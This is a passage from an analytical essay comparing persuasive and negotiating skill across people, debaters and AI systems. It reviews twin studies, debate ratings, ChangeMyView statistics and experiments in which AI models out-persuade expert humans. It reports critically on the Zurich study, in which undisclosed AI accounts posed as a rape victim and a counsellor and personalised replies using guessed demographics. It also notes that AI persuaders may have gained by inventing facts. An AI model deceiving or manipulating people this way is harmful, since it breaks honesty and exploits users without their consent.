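Much of the gap between the 46% share here and the shares for auctioneers (0.2%) and canvassers in British Columbia (3% to 5%) comes from the setting. An exercise produces a score in points, which contains more information than a yes or a no. The students also all worked from the same instructions, whereas an auctioneer's results depend mostly on which cars come up for sale. When there is less variation from other sources, the same difference in skill makes up a larger share of the total variation.

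The 46% may also include people's effects as opponents, since the Program on Negotiation attributes it both to negotiators' own behaviour and to how their counterparts reacted. If half came from each, a student's own effect would explain about 23% of the variance in a single score. Each student would then need about 13 negotiations, instead of the three or four they had, for skill to explain 80% of the variance in average scores. If the whole 46% were the student's own effect, they would need about five.

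People seem to behave similarly with different opponents. In *Negotiator Consistency, Counterpart Consistency, and Reciprocity in Behavior Across Partners*, Elfenbein, Curhan and Eisenkraft (2023) coded people's behavior in round-robins of four and found extensive consistency from one partner to the next. They also found that the two people in a negotiation tended to behave alike, which makes it harder to give either of them sole credit for the result.

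### Twins as stand-ins

A rematch between Dora and Gus wouldn't cleanly separate the effect of their pairing from luck, because Gus would already know how much Dora will concede, and Dora might want revenge. An earlier negotiation can also affect how someone negotiates with a new opponent. MIT News describes research by Becker and Curhan on how a negotiation that feels like a victory can harm the next one, although at a shipping company the effect was gone by the following day.

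In *On the relative importance of individual-level characteristics and dyadic interaction effects*, Elfenbein, Eisenkraft and colleagues (2018) solved the problem by studying twins. They recruited 124 pairs at an annual twins festival in Twinsburg, Ohio, to haggle over imaginary used furniture for prizes of $1 to $20, according to WashU's *Twin peeks* (2018). The researchers took four pairs at a time and split each pair between two tents. In each tent, two people sold furniture to the other two. Whenever two people bargained in one tent, their twins bargained with each other in the second tent. About 5% of the negotiations ended without a deal.

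If Gus beat Dora by luck, his twin would have no reason to do unusually well against Dora's twin, but if Gus has a knack for handling people like Dora, he and his twin should both do better in these matchups than their results against other opponents would suggest. The pairing effect is measured by how closely these differences between actual and expected results match across the tents.

The pairing explained more of the variation in money than individual differences did, accounting for over a quarter of it according to Elfenbein (2021) in *Individual differences in negotiation*. But for subjective results, such as how satisfied people were, individual differences explained more than twice as much as the pairing.

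Twins are imperfect copies, so the method probably understates both effects. It should understate the effect of pairing more, because a pairing is reproduced only if both twins act like their siblings. The method is therefore unlikely to explain the finding that pairing matters more for money, though that finding comes from 124 pairs of twins and one simple exercise.

This is harder to reconcile with the 2008 result. If pairing explained somewhat more than a quarter of the variance and individuals explained less, individuals probably mattered less than they did among the MBA students. The tasks may explain some of the difference, because haggling over a price leaves little to do except push and hold out, while a merger has several issues that a skilled negotiator can trade against one another. The 2008 study also could not measure pairing separately, so it could not have shown that pairing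 mattered more than individuals did.

Elfenbein told WashU that "maybe there is no one best negotiator", and that the right person to send may depend on the opponent. That is good advice for a company that knows whom it will face, but one that doesn't should still send Dora, who does best on average even though she loses to Gus. The result is also a reason to be careful with stories of great persuaders, because someone can repeatedly win over one difficult person and still be ordinary with everybody else.

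Little is known about what makes a good pairing. Wilson, DeRue and colleagues (2016) found that negotiators with similar levels of extraversion and agreeableness felt more positive and reached more efficient and more even deals. Similarity in race, age or gender made almost no difference to the canvassers' results, so if similarity helps, it may have to be similarity in personality. Similarity also can't explain why one person regularly gets a better deal than another, because an even split favors neither side.

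### Why personality predicts so little

*On the role of personality, cognitive ability, and emotional intelligence* (Sharma, Bottom and Elfenbein, 2013) pooled the results of many studies in a meta-analysis and found that cognitive ability, emotional intelligence and many personality traits predicted negotiation outcomes. Of the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), only conscientiousness did not predict any outcomes. The paper concluded that most negotiation researchers had been mistaken for decades in believing that individual differences hardly mattered. That belief goes back to a 1975 review by Rubin and Brown. Elfenbein writes that the review's pessimism led researchers largely to abandon the topic.

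Even that exception may come from the way researchers run their exercises. Conscientious people prepare, but in a typical exercise everyone gets the same preparation. *From Preparation to Performance* (2025) relaxed this constraint and found that conscientious people planned more and got better results for themselves.

The meta-analysis overturned the claim that traits are irrelevant, but Elfenbein, who worked on it, still called them "relatively modest" predictors in 2021. In the 2008 study, students' scores were only minimally related to particular traits, according to the Program on Negotiation's *Conflict Management and Negotiation*. Gender, ethnic background and attractiveness were not closely related to scores either. *People prefer to negotiate with women* (Townsend, Kray and Delecourt, 2026) likewise found that women and men did equally well economically, although partners liked the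 women more, even when they didn't know whom they were dealing with.

It may seem odd that people perform so consistently when nothing about them predicts how well they will perform. But steady performance can have many small causes. Suppose that stable differences make up 46% of the variance in scores, and that a trait has a correlation of 0.3 with a person's true level. Its correlation with a single score is then

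**0.3 × √0.46 = 0.20**

so it explains only 4% of the variance, and a small study could easily miss it. Ten independent traits of this kind would together explain 90% of the stable differences, even though each looked unimportant on its own.

A trait can also help in one way and hurt in another. Highly intelligent students in the 2008 study created more value than others but claimed slightly less of it for themselves, so their overall scores were not significantly better. Broad traits can hide a similar conflict between their parts. Sharma (2015), in *The Role of Affect, Personality, and Intelligence in Negotiation*, found that assertiveness, a part of extraversion, and compassion, a part of agreeableness, predicted results both in the laboratory and at work. Some traits help only against certain opponents. A competitive negotiator may outdo a cooperative one but deadlock with another competitive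 one.

Negotiating skill depends partly on things other than personality. In the 2008 study, students with positive beliefs about negotiation, such as the belief that people can improve at it, did better. It is unclear whether these beliefs help or whether people who are already good at negotiating find them easier to hold. The call-centre agents' advantage came partly from knowing sales techniques.

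### Steady winners and narrow margins

None of these variance shares measures how far ahead the best negotiators are. A large share means that the same people keep coming out ahead, but their margin could be tiny or huge. For example, if Dora got $51 of $100 from every opponent and everyone else split evenly with each other, the identity of the two people would explain all of the variance, even though Dora would get only $1 more than an even split.

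Calculating how far the best negotiators exceed the average requires the spread of scores in points or money. Suppose that scores in an exercise average 6,000 points with a standard deviation of 1,000 (invented figures), which includes the effects of luck and the quality of the opposition. If stable differences between negotiators accounted for 46% of the variance, as among the MBA students, the standard deviation due to those differences alone would be 1,000 × √0.46, or about 680 points. On a bell curve, the best of a hundred negotiators would then score about 28% above average. If a negotiator's own effect accounted for only 23% of the variance, the best would score about 20% above average. If the standard deviation of scores were 100 points instead of 1,000, these margins would be only about 3% and 2%.

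Even if the best negotiators really do score more points, their lead would not show how many times as persuasive they are. Points in a negotiation exercise have no natural zero, and studies rarely include a baseline group of people who accept the first reasonable offer.

### Where are the experts?

Students are a poor sample for finding the best negotiators. An MBA class of 150 is unlikely to include anyone as good as the best professional, and its members are fairly similar in age and education, which narrows the spread in skill. The professional mediators in car sales differed widely, but a mediator helps two other people agree and doesn't have to defend a price of their own.

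Exercises also leave out much of what a professional does. Elfenbein points out that real negotiators can often choose whom to deal with, and may improve their alternatives or bring in new issues. A negotiator who does these things well could earn far more than an equally persuasive colleague. Negotiators' results therefore probably differ more in real life than in the laboratory, although some of the extra difference would come from judgement and preparation rather than persuasiveness.

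Studies of people at work might settle the matter, and the meta-analysis did find that traits predicted results better in field data than in the laboratory. But field studies of personality have mostly relied on negotiators' self-reports or supervisors' ratings. For example, Sharma, Elfenbein and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Negotiation Performance from Personality Traits*, studied marketing managers, lawyers and construction supervisors, and found that ambitious and likable people got higher negotiation ratings from their own supervisors. Likable people may be better negotiators, or supervisors may rate people they like more generously. The study by Townsend and colleagues slightly supports the second explanation, because negotiators whose partners liked them more did no better economically.

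Negotiation competitions could help identify exceptional negotiators because entrants face several opponents under the same rules. But Smolinski (2023) writes in *In Search of Master Negotiators* that scholars have not agreed on how to measure performance in these competitions, so the winner of one might not win under another's scoring. Negotiation researcher Kopelman notes that there is too little research on expert negotiators for teachers to use them as models for students.

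## Debate rankings and success rates in online arguments

Competitive debating has agreed rules, which negotiation contests lack. Debaters argue for or against a set motion, face many opponents and leave a long record of wins and losses. However, judges decide who argued better, and they can do that without changing their own view of the motion. A champion debater may therefore have only a modest effect on what listeners believe.

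Oxford-style debates come closer to measuring persuasion, because the audience votes on the motion before and after. The team that sways more of the audience wins, and winners tend to pursue their opponents' points instead of promoting their own ideas throughout (*Conversational Flow in Oxford-style Debates*, 2016). But a swing of two points counts the same as a swing of twenty, and the winners may have had the easier side. A model in *Winning on the Merits* (2017) picked the winning side in 118 such debates with 73.7% accuracy, partly by estimating the inherent strength of each side's arguments.

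### How a small edge becomes a winning record

Chess players have *Elo ratings*, which rise when they win and fall when they lose. Three debaters proposed the same system for university debating in the Monash Association of Debaters' *Monash Debating Review* (2014). If one debater's rating is *d* points higher than the opponent's, that debater's expected chance of winning is

**P(win) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))**

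A lead of 100 points gives a 64% chance of winning, 200 points gives 76%, and 400 points gives 91%.

Suppose Hana's speeches win over 6% of the audience on average and Ivo's win over 5%. Whoever wins over more people wins the debate. Each speaker's result varies between debates with a standard deviation of half a percentage point, so Hana's lead over Ivo averages 1 point with a standard deviation of about 0.7, and she beats him 92% of the time. The formula converts that win rate to a rating gap of about 430 points. In a knockout tournament against 31 opponents as good as Ivo, Hana would win about two-thirds of the time, and each opponent would win about 1% of the time. She wins over only six people for every five that Ivo does, but a list of champions would make her look far more persuasive than her rivals.

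If their results varied ten times as much but their average effects stayed the same, Hana would win only 56% of their debates, and the rating gap would shrink to about 40 points. A rating gap therefore can't show how many times as persuasive one debater is as another.

Scores from a real tournament show a similar pattern. Hobart and William Smith Colleges in New York State published the scores from a university debating round robin in which each speaker received ten ballots (HWS, 2023). Twelve of the speakers averaged between 78.0 and 81.9 points, with a mean of 79.5, so the best was 3% above average. A speaker's scores typically varied by about 1.6 points from ballot to ballot. After correcting for this variation, the standard deviation between speakers is about 1 point. Shrinkage reduces the top speaker's lead over the mean from 2.4 points to about 1.9, which would still be enough to outscore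 an average speaker in this group on about 80% of ballots.

The 3% figure measures persuasive effect no better than a rating does. Judges used only a small part of the scale, and the scale has no natural zero, like points in a negotiation exercise. The speakers were also competitive debaters, who probably differ less from one another than people in general do.

### Skill and practice on Debate.org

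On Debate.org, two users debated in writing for two to ten rounds, and other users then voted on who had done better. Luu, Tan and Smith (2019) used the site's records to estimate individual skill in *Measuring Online Debaters’ Persuasive Skill from Text over Time*. They had hoped to count voters who changed their minds, but most voters kept their original position and favoured the debater they already agreed with. The researchers therefore counted only the voters who had disagreed with a debater beforehand and still found that debater more convincing. They treated the debater with more of these votes as the winner.

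This is a better measure of persuasion than an ordinary vote, although voters can find a debater on the other side convincing without changing their minds. The remaining sample had 4,486 debates among 1,284 users, each of whom had completed at least five.

Luu and colleagues tested whether past performance predicts the next result by forecasting each debate without looking at what the debaters wrote in it. A forecaster could be right almost 59% of the time by always predicting a win for the user who had accepted the challenge. That user often had the last word and could choose whom to debate. By the Elo formula, this advantage, which is unrelated to skill at arguing, is worth about 60 rating points.

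The best forecasts of who would win combined each debater's Elo rating with features of their earlier writing, such as its length and emotional language. These forecasts were more accurate than those based on ratings alone and nearly as accurate as those based on the text of the debate itself. The writing features predicted results at least as well as the ratings did, even though they included no information about past wins. This suggests that skill lasts from one debate to the next, but that a short record of wins and losses measures it poorly. About half of the errors came from debates in which one user had no history.

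Factors other than argument also carry over from one debate to the next. Durmus and Cardie (2019), in *Modeling the Factors of User Success in Online Debate*, predicted success best by combining debaters' language with their social interactions on the site.

The evidence that practice helps is weaker. Luu and colleagues gave each user their final Elo rating and looked for upsets, in which the debater with the lower rating won. Upsets were less common in the last fifth of users' debates than in the first fifth, which they took as a sign that users had improved. But an Elo rating depends more on recent results than on old ones, so final ratings would fit the last debates better than the first even if nobody had improved.

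Recent debates were also more useful than early ones for forecasting, which suggests that skill changes. The hundred best debaters wrote more as they gained experience and combined cautious phrases with the debate's key terms more often, while the hundred worst didn't improve. However, the model that ranked the debaters used these same features, so some of the contrast comes from the ranking method.

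### Totals and success rates on ChangeMyView

ChangeMyView is a Reddit forum where people post an opinion with their reasons and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes the poster's view, the poster awards it a mark called a *delta* and explains what changed. *Winning Arguments* (Tan, Niculae and colleagues, 2016) describes this system, which includes a public leaderboard of users' total deltas.

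A delta is better evidence of persuasion than a judge's verdict because the person being persuaded awards it. But it doesn't show how far that person moved, and there is no comparison group of posters who got no replies. Deltas also depend partly on timing. In discussions with at least ten challengers, Tan and colleagues found that the first two were three times as likely to earn a delta as the tenth. Early arrival also helped first-time users, so the advantage doesn't come only from experienced users getting there first.

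A user's rank on the leaderboard mostly reflects how much they comment. In *Analyzing Persuasion Strategies of Debaters on Social Media* (Wiegmann, Al-Khatib and colleagues, 2022), the number of comments a user posted had a correlation of 0.72 with their total deltas, but only 0.02 with the share of their comments that earned a delta.

Success rates are also coarse for users who have posted little. Among 13,254 users with at least ten direct replies to posts, 80% had never earned a delta. Wiegmann and colleagues classed those who had never earned one as poor debaters, those with a success rate of at least 5% as good, and those in between as average. Nobody with 20 comments or fewer can therefore be average, because a single delta gives them a rate of at least 5%.

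Suppose everyone has the same 2.7% chance of earning a delta with each comment, a realistic figure for the forum. Of the users with ten comments, 76% would have no deltas and count as poor, and the other 24% would count as good. About 3% would have two or more deltas, which would make them look at least seven times as persuasive as average. Much of the apparent difference between good and poor debaters could therefore be luck.

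A fairer test is to identify successful users by their past record and track their later results. Manzoor, Jo and Montgomery (2022), in *Status Biases in Deliberation Online*, recorded how many deltas users had earned before late December 2020 and followed the same users for about ten weeks. The rates below come from the paper's totals.

| Deltas already earned | Users | Posts challenged per user | Share of those posts that earned a delta |
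|---|---|---|---|
| 1–9 | 18,892 | 1.1 | 5.8% |
| 10–39 | 844 | 7.9 | 5.8% |
| 40–99 | 157 | 27.5 | 6.0% |
| 100 or more | 72 | 76.0 | 6.9% |

Users in the top group earned about 80 times as many new deltas per person as those in the bottom group, but their success rate was only about a fifth higher. The rest of the difference came from challenging more posts. The table leaves out people who had never earned a delta, who would probably have done worse, so it understates the gap between top users and everybody else. Group averages could also hide a few exceptional individuals.

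### How much reputation adds

Each user's delta count appears next to their name, so even the top group's small lead might come from reputation. Manzoor and colleagues tested this by hiding the counts of a randomly chosen half of users. Among users with more than 40 deltas, hiding the count cut the average success rate by 2.3 percentage points, or 41%. Among those with 10 to 40, it raised the rate by 1.2 points, or 84%. It made no detectable difference for users with fewer than 10.

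Manzoor and colleagues suggest that posters see a moderate count as a bad sign and a high one as a good sign. The estimate for the high group is uncertain because it rests on only 229 users. The averages in the experiment are lower than the rates in the table, especially for the middle group, probably because users who posted nothing count as having a zero success rate. If so, hiding the counts may have changed how often people posted as well as how persuasive they were.

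*Influence via Ethos* reports a larger study, covering seven years and more than a million debates. It estimates that ten extra reputation points raise a user's chance of success by 31% of the platform's average success rate. If that average were 3%, ten points would add about 0.9 percentage points. The study relied on differences in reputation that came from how much competition users had faced in earlier debates, not on random assignment, and it adjusted for the text of their arguments.

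Both studies found that a high reputation helps, but their results differ for users with moderate reputations, who did better in the experiment when their counts were hidden. The experiment also found that reputation helped high-status users by more than their lead in the table, so it could account for all of that lead.

### The University of Zurich experiment

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments on ChangeMyView. Their extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), compares three kinds of AI comment with comments by human users. The "generic" comments responded only to the post. The "personalised" ones also used the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another AI model had guessed from their posting history. A model trained on comments that had earned deltas wrote the "community-aligned"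 ones. The percentiles give each success rate's rank among people who had posted at least 30 comments in the year before the experiment. Experts are those in this group who had also earned at least 30 deltas before that year.

| Comments | Success rate | Percentile among users | Percentile among experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised AI | 18.0% | 99th | 98th |
| Generic AI | 16.8% | 98th | 96th |
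| Community-aligned AI | 9.0% | 88th | 75th |
| All human users | 2.7% | – | – |

Nobody had told the forum's users that they were in an experiment. The moderators learned of it afterwards and revealed it in April 2025. The CMV Mod Team (2025), in *META*, objected that the researchers had manipulated people without their consent and broken the forum's rule against undisclosed AI. The accounts had also posed as, among others, a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

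The researchers replied that disclosure would have made the study impossible, that they had checked every comment for harm, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules. The university's ethics commission formally warned the lead researcher, but the university initially defended publication, saying the risks were minimal. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the information scientist Casey Fiesler disputed this, calling the experiment one of the worst ethics violations she had seen. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether people would still trust that they were talking to humans on the forum.

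Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "improper and highly unethical" and considered legal action, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The researchers then apologised, decided not to publish and permanently stopped using the data, as Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reported.

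### What the 99th percentile leaves out

A percentile rank doesn't show how far the AI comments were ahead of the people just below them. The success rates are more informative. The top 1% of human users had about six times the average success rate, a much wider spread than in Manzoor and colleagues' data. Luck explains some of this spread. But if all users had the average chance of success and made 30 comments each, fewer than one in 5,000 would have a success rate above 18%. In the Zurich data, about one in 170 did. The best users must have had some other advantage, which could be skill, reputation, early replies or a good choice of posts to answer.

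The AI would probably have ranked even higher if the researchers had removed luck from the human rates, because some of the people who ranked above it had probably just been lucky.

The experiment may also have overstated the AI's success. The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but excluded those that were later deleted, leaving 478. If none of the deleted posts would have produced a delta, and deletions were equally common for all three kinds of comment, the personalised comments' success rate would fall from 18% to about 8%. That is still three times the human average, but it would rank lower unless deletions had also inflated the human rates.

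The AI also had help that few human users have. Software wrote 16 drafts of each reply, and another model chose the best in a knockout tournament. The replies appeared ten minutes to three hours after the post, usually near the start of that range. The results held when the researchers adjusted for timing, but they could not adjust for the false identities in the same way. An honest person can't invent a traumatic experience to suit each post, so part of the AI's success may have come from lying. Reputation is a less likely explanation, because the three kinds of comment together earned only about 70 deltas, spread across at least 13 accounts.

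### A language model in formal debates

An AI model ranked lower in an experiment with judged debates. In *This House Debates AI*, Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, take part in 100 written debates against 20 experienced human debaters. Five people read each six-turn debate without knowing who the debaters were, chose a winner and scored both sides on 11 qualities.

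The model won 51.2% of the time, which would put its Elo rating about 8 points above its average opponent's. With five verdicts on each debate, chance could move the win rate by at least four percentage points either way, so the model was roughly level with the human debaters.

The model nevertheless ranked sixth of the 21 debaters on average score. The ranking depended on the quality scores, and the model generally did better than the humans on clarity, confidence and formality but only equalled them on convincingness, evidence and originality. Each human also had far fewer debates than the model, so luck affected the human scores more.

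Readers' opinions tended to move towards the side they named as the winner, whether that side was human or AI. This is some evidence that debaters who win also tend to change minds, though readers may have named a side as the winner because they had already come to agree with it.

Llama 3.1 is an old model, so its result is a poor guide to what current systems can do. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that frontier systems changed attitudes more than world championship debaters did.

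## Laypeople, debaters, canvassers and AI systems on one persuasion task

Debaters are measured by ratings, canvassers by their effect on votes and call-centre agents by revenue per call. Because these scales are different, separate studies of each group can't show whether a champion debater is more persuasive than a professional canvasser, or how far either exceeds someone with no training. Hackenburg and colleagues, most of whom work at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute, gave debaters, canvassers, ordinary people and AI systems the same task. They published the results in June 2026 as *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* and released a revised version in November as *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. The revision changed some figures and added a survey of the same persuadees, conducted months after the original conversations.

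### The conversations and the people who held them

The experiments ran from October 2025 to May 2026 with 6,923 persuadees from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. In the first three experiments, a person or an AI system argued by text for a position on British policy, such as keeping the monarchy, abolishing the two-child benefit cap or banning social media for under-16s. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and persuadees answered three questions about the position before and after. The comparison group had a neutral chat with ChatGPT instead. Nobody told the persuadees whether their partner was human.

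The least prepared persuaders were the random laypeople, 132 Prolific workers who were roughly representative of the British population. They earned £12 an hour, plus £10 if they finished in the top tenth, and had no advance notice or practice.

The 87 selected laypeople had come through the three-week elimination tournament, in which they held about 13 conversations each. They had learned only whether they advanced, not how much they had persuaded anyone. In the main experiment they earned £24 an hour and had four days' notice.

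The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and they included four world champions and eleven continental champions. They voted on which ten positions everyone would argue for, spent about eight paid hours researching them and held about five practice conversations each.

Later, 43 of the debaters returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could chat with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions and see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the persuadee. They could also pick any point in an old conversation and see what the AI would have written there.

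Finally, 19 professional canvassers came from a British fundraising company. Their median experience was about 10,000 conversations. They earned £140 an hour and received the ten positions a week in advance.

All the groups except the random laypeople competed for prizes of £1,000, £750, £500 and £250. The selected laypeople and the debaters also earned a bonus for each conversation in proportion to their effectiveness, with £15 for matching the AI. These bonuses averaged between £8 and £10, so both groups had good reason to try hard.

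### The human groups compared

| Group | Conversations | Preparation | Persuasive effect | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 1,108 | None | 4.7 pp | 3.3 to 6.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 975 | A week's notice | 6.9 pp | 5.4 to 8.5 |
| Selected laypeople | 993 | 13 tournament conversations | 7.2 pp | 5.8 to 8.7 |
| Elite debaters | 1,030 | 8 hours' research, 5 conversations | 8.3 pp | 6.8 to 9.7 |
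| Coached debaters | 1,081 | A further 8 hours' coaching and 20 conversations | 9.7 pp | 7.7 to 11.8 |

The most persuasive group had about twice the effect of the least persuasive one. This difference reflects the combined effect of everything that separates a world-class debater from a random member of the public with no preparation, including talent, years of competition, research, coaching and the chance of a £1,000 prize.

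The canvassers, despite their long experience, were not clearly more persuasive than the winners of an amateur tournament. However, their experience came from talking to people about charities, and this task required typing messages about policy. They outperformed the random laypeople by about 2 points, but the true difference could be much smaller because the two ranges overlap.

The benefit of coaching is also uncertain. A direct comparison of the debaters before and after coaching showed a gain of 1.0 point, with a 95% range from −0.5 to 2.5. Their writing had clearly changed, with messages 19% longer and containing 54% more checkable factual claims. A gain of 1.0 point would be about 12% of their effect before coaching, and the top of the range would be about 30%, so the debaters could have benefited as much from coaching as the call-centre agents did from their meetings.

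### How much individuals differed

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated a separate effect for each persuader in the first two experiments. This gave 318 estimates for 275 people, because the returning debaters had one from before coaching and one from after. The pooled between-persuader standard deviation was 0.7 percentage points. If the effects were normally distributed with that spread, 95% of the people in a group would be within about 1.4 points of the group's average, so the groups differed from one another far more than their members did.

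The spread varied somewhat between the pooled groups. Among the elite debaters, the estimated spread was exactly zero after the correction for luck, so the researchers used the pooled 0.7 for them instead. For the selected laypeople, they calculated a 0.09% chance that a new member would outdo the AI systems, whose average effect was 13.9 points. If effects follow a bell curve, that implies a standard deviation of about 2 points. The chances were smaller in the other groups, which implies a spread of less than about 1.4 points among the coached debaters and less than about 3 among the random laypeople.

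All these figures are imprecise because a single conversation is an unreliable measure of skill. Judging from the width of the published ranges, the result of one conversation varies by roughly 20 points for reasons unrelated to who did the persuading. Each elite debater held about 20 conversations in the main experiment, so luck alone could easily move a debater's average by 4 or 5 points. A true spread of 0.7 points is very hard to detect under these conditions, and the data could not rule out a pooled spread of zero or of nearly 2 points.

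The highest individual estimate was 9.9 points, for a coached debater, 0.2 points above that group's average. This estimate had been shrunk toward the group average, so the small gap doesn't show that the best debater was barely better than the rest. With a true spread of 0.7 points and 25 conversations, the shrinkage formula keeps only about 3% of a debater's raw lead over that average. A coached debater whose raw average matched the AI's 13.9 points would therefore receive an estimate of about 9.8.

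The researchers therefore repeated the comparison without shrinkage, and three of the 318 estimates were then significantly above the AI's average (one-sided test, 5% level). Hackenburg and colleagues point out that chance would produce about 16, but that figure assumes every human was exactly as persuasive as the AI. If everyone instead performed at the average of their own group, chance would produce only about one. Finding three is therefore very weak evidence that a few people were better than their group's average, and even the strongest of the three results was not convincing among 318 estimates.

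Researchers would need about 180 conversations with a particular debater to show with reasonable confidence that the debater's true effect was 13.9 points rather than 9.7, and nobody in the experiment held nearly that many. Even if the researchers had measured all 275 people perfectly and found nobody more persuasive than the AI, as many as one in ninety similar people could still be more persuasive than it. The researchers' estimate of less than one in a thousand depends on skill following a bell curve.

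### Why the tournament winners were so far ahead

The selected laypeople had an effect 2.5 points larger than the random ones. A rough calculation, which is not in the paper, shows that this lead is surprisingly large if persuaders differ by only 0.7 points. On a bell curve, the top tenth average about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. If the tournament had picked out the most persuasive tenth perfectly, their lead would have been

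**1.75 × 0.7 = 1.2 points**

That is half their lead. Perfect selection would explain the full 2.5-point lead only if the spread were about 1.4 points (2.5 / 1.75).

The tournament cannot have identified the most skilled persuaders perfectly. Over 13 conversations, luck would give a person's average result a standard deviation of about 5.5 points, many times larger than the differences in skill that the tournament was meant to detect. The table shows how large the winners' lead would have been if it came only from selection, and how good the best of a hundred random laypeople would be.

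| True spread among laypeople | Lead with perfect selection | Lead after 13 noisy conversations | Expected best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 pp | 1.2 pp | 0.2 pp | 6.5 pp (1.4 times the average) |
| 1.4 pp | 2.5 pp | 0.6 pp | 8.2 pp (1.7 times) |
| 2 pp | 3.5 pp | 1.2 pp | 9.7 pp (2.1 times) |
| 3 pp | 5.3 pp | 2.5 pp | 12.2 pp (2.6 times) |

With realistic noise, selection explains the whole lead only if laypeople differ by about 3 points. That is hard to reconcile with the pooled estimate of 0.7, although that estimate includes debaters, who may be more alike than laypeople.

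Selection may instead have mattered less than the winners' other advantages. The tournament gave them three hours of practice. They also earned twice as much per hour as the random laypeople, knew about the task four days ahead and could win £1,000. Any of these might have helped, and the experiment had no group of randomly chosen people with the same practice and pay to compare them with. Chance may also have contributed to their lead of 2.5 points, which has a 95% range of very roughly 1 to 4.

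Laypeople therefore probably differ by more than 0.7 points, perhaps by 1 to 2, and practice and money probably account for much of the winners' lead. If so, the best of a hundred ordinary people would be about 1.5 to 2 times as persuasive as the average one. The call-centre data gave a similar figure for revenue per call, if revenue follows a normal or lognormal distribution.

### The AI systems' lead

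The AI systems moved persuadees by an average of 13.9 points in the first two experiments, three times the effect of the random laypeople and about 1.4 times that of the coached debaters. In the experiment with coached debaters, the AI's effect was 4.1 points larger than theirs (95% range 2.5 to 5.7). In the third experiment, it was 5.9 points larger than that of the professional canvassers.

These comparisons are with group averages, whereas superhuman persuasion means doing better than the best human. If the coached debaters' true effects had a spread of 0.7 points, the best of the 43 would probably have an effect of about 11.2 points. With a spread of 1.4, it would be closer to 12.7. The AI would still be ahead of the best debater, but by 1 to 3 points instead of the 4 points by which it beat the average debater. On this task, the AI systems were therefore probably more persuasive than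 everyone tested, though not by a wide margin.

The average covers six models from four companies. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.6 were the most persuasive, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026), followed by models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. The models also had the advantage of a tested strategy, because the researchers told them to concentrate on giving information, which earlier experiments had found worked best. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, describes one such experiment, in which conversations with 19 language models moved people by about 10 points on average and the models that used more facts were more persuasive. The human persuaders got no feedback on how persuasive they were until the coaching sessions, so they had to guess which of their arguments worked.

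The AI led on all ten positions, by 3.0 to 9.6 points, and its lead was statistically clear in 45 of the 49 subgroups of persuadees in the November version. The lead was larger among people who started out less favourable to the position, at 8.7 points for someone a quarter of the way up the range of initial attitudes and 3.7 for someone three quarters of the way up. This may be partly because, as with the car-sale mediators, easy cases leave little room for anyone to do better.

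About one persuadee in twenty left before giving a final rating. In the first two experiments, people who talked to humans were more likely to leave, which could have distorted the comparison. The AI remained ahead even when the researchers made the least favourable assumptions about the people who left.

### Length, speed and facts

Elite debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI's averaged 294 words and appeared in less than a second. To test whether length and speed explained the AI's lead, the researchers added a version that had to write about 51 words per message and wait about 92 seconds before sending each one. The models followed the word limit only loosely, so the researchers adjusted it daily to bring the overall average close to the debaters'.

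The constrained AI, which was held to the pace of a human typist, was about as persuasive as the coached debaters, the best human group. The difference was 0.0 points, with a 95% range of −1.7 to 1.6. The unconstrained AI, which argued for the same positions in the same experiment, beat the constrained one by 4.2 points. Its whole lead over the debaters thus came from throughput, the amount of written content a persuader produces in a given time.

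The experiment changed length and speed together, so we can't tell which mattered more. Someone who waits a minute and a half for each reply may lose interest, whatever the reply contains. People rated their enjoyment of conversations with the constrained AI 6.4 points lower and felt less understood by it. But their ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned fell further, by about 12 points each, which suggests that the loss of information did more damage than the waiting.

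Hackenburg and colleagues favour a more specific explanation, that the AI persuaded people by supplying more facts. Their software counted about 37 checkable claims per conversation from the unconstrained AI and 12 from the constrained one. Across the groups of humans and versions of the AI, the average number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasive effect. Once the researchers allowed for the number of claims, the remaining difference between humans and AI was too small to distinguish from zero.

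However, the correlation between group averages is weaker evidence than the experiment with length and speed, because the groups with more claims per conversation also differed in training, effort and writing ability. One comparison also doesn't fit the correlation. Coaching added about 1.6 claims per conversation for the debaters, an increase of 54%, which implies that they went from about 3 claims to between 4 and 5. The constrained AI made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters but persuaded no better, so the debaters must have persuaded more with each claim or made up for having fewer claims in some other way. Facts may explain much of the difference in persuasiveness between long and short messages without explaining why one person's short messages work better than another's.

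Checkable claims can also be false. Some of the AI models were more accurate on average than the human groups and others were far less accurate, so an AI could gain an advantage from having more facts available or from making them up more readily.

The chat interface limited how much the human persuaders could write. The researchers disabled copying and pasting for everyone to keep AI-written text out of the human conversations. Human persuaders also could not type while waiting for a reply, so they had to compose every message while the other person waited. Outside the experiment, a campaigner who answers the same objections every day could paste in a prepared 300-word answer. If volume made the AI more persuasive, that campaigner should be able to close some of the gap. The coached debaters' 9.7 points are therefore closer to a human ceiling for typing live than to one for written persuasion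 in general.

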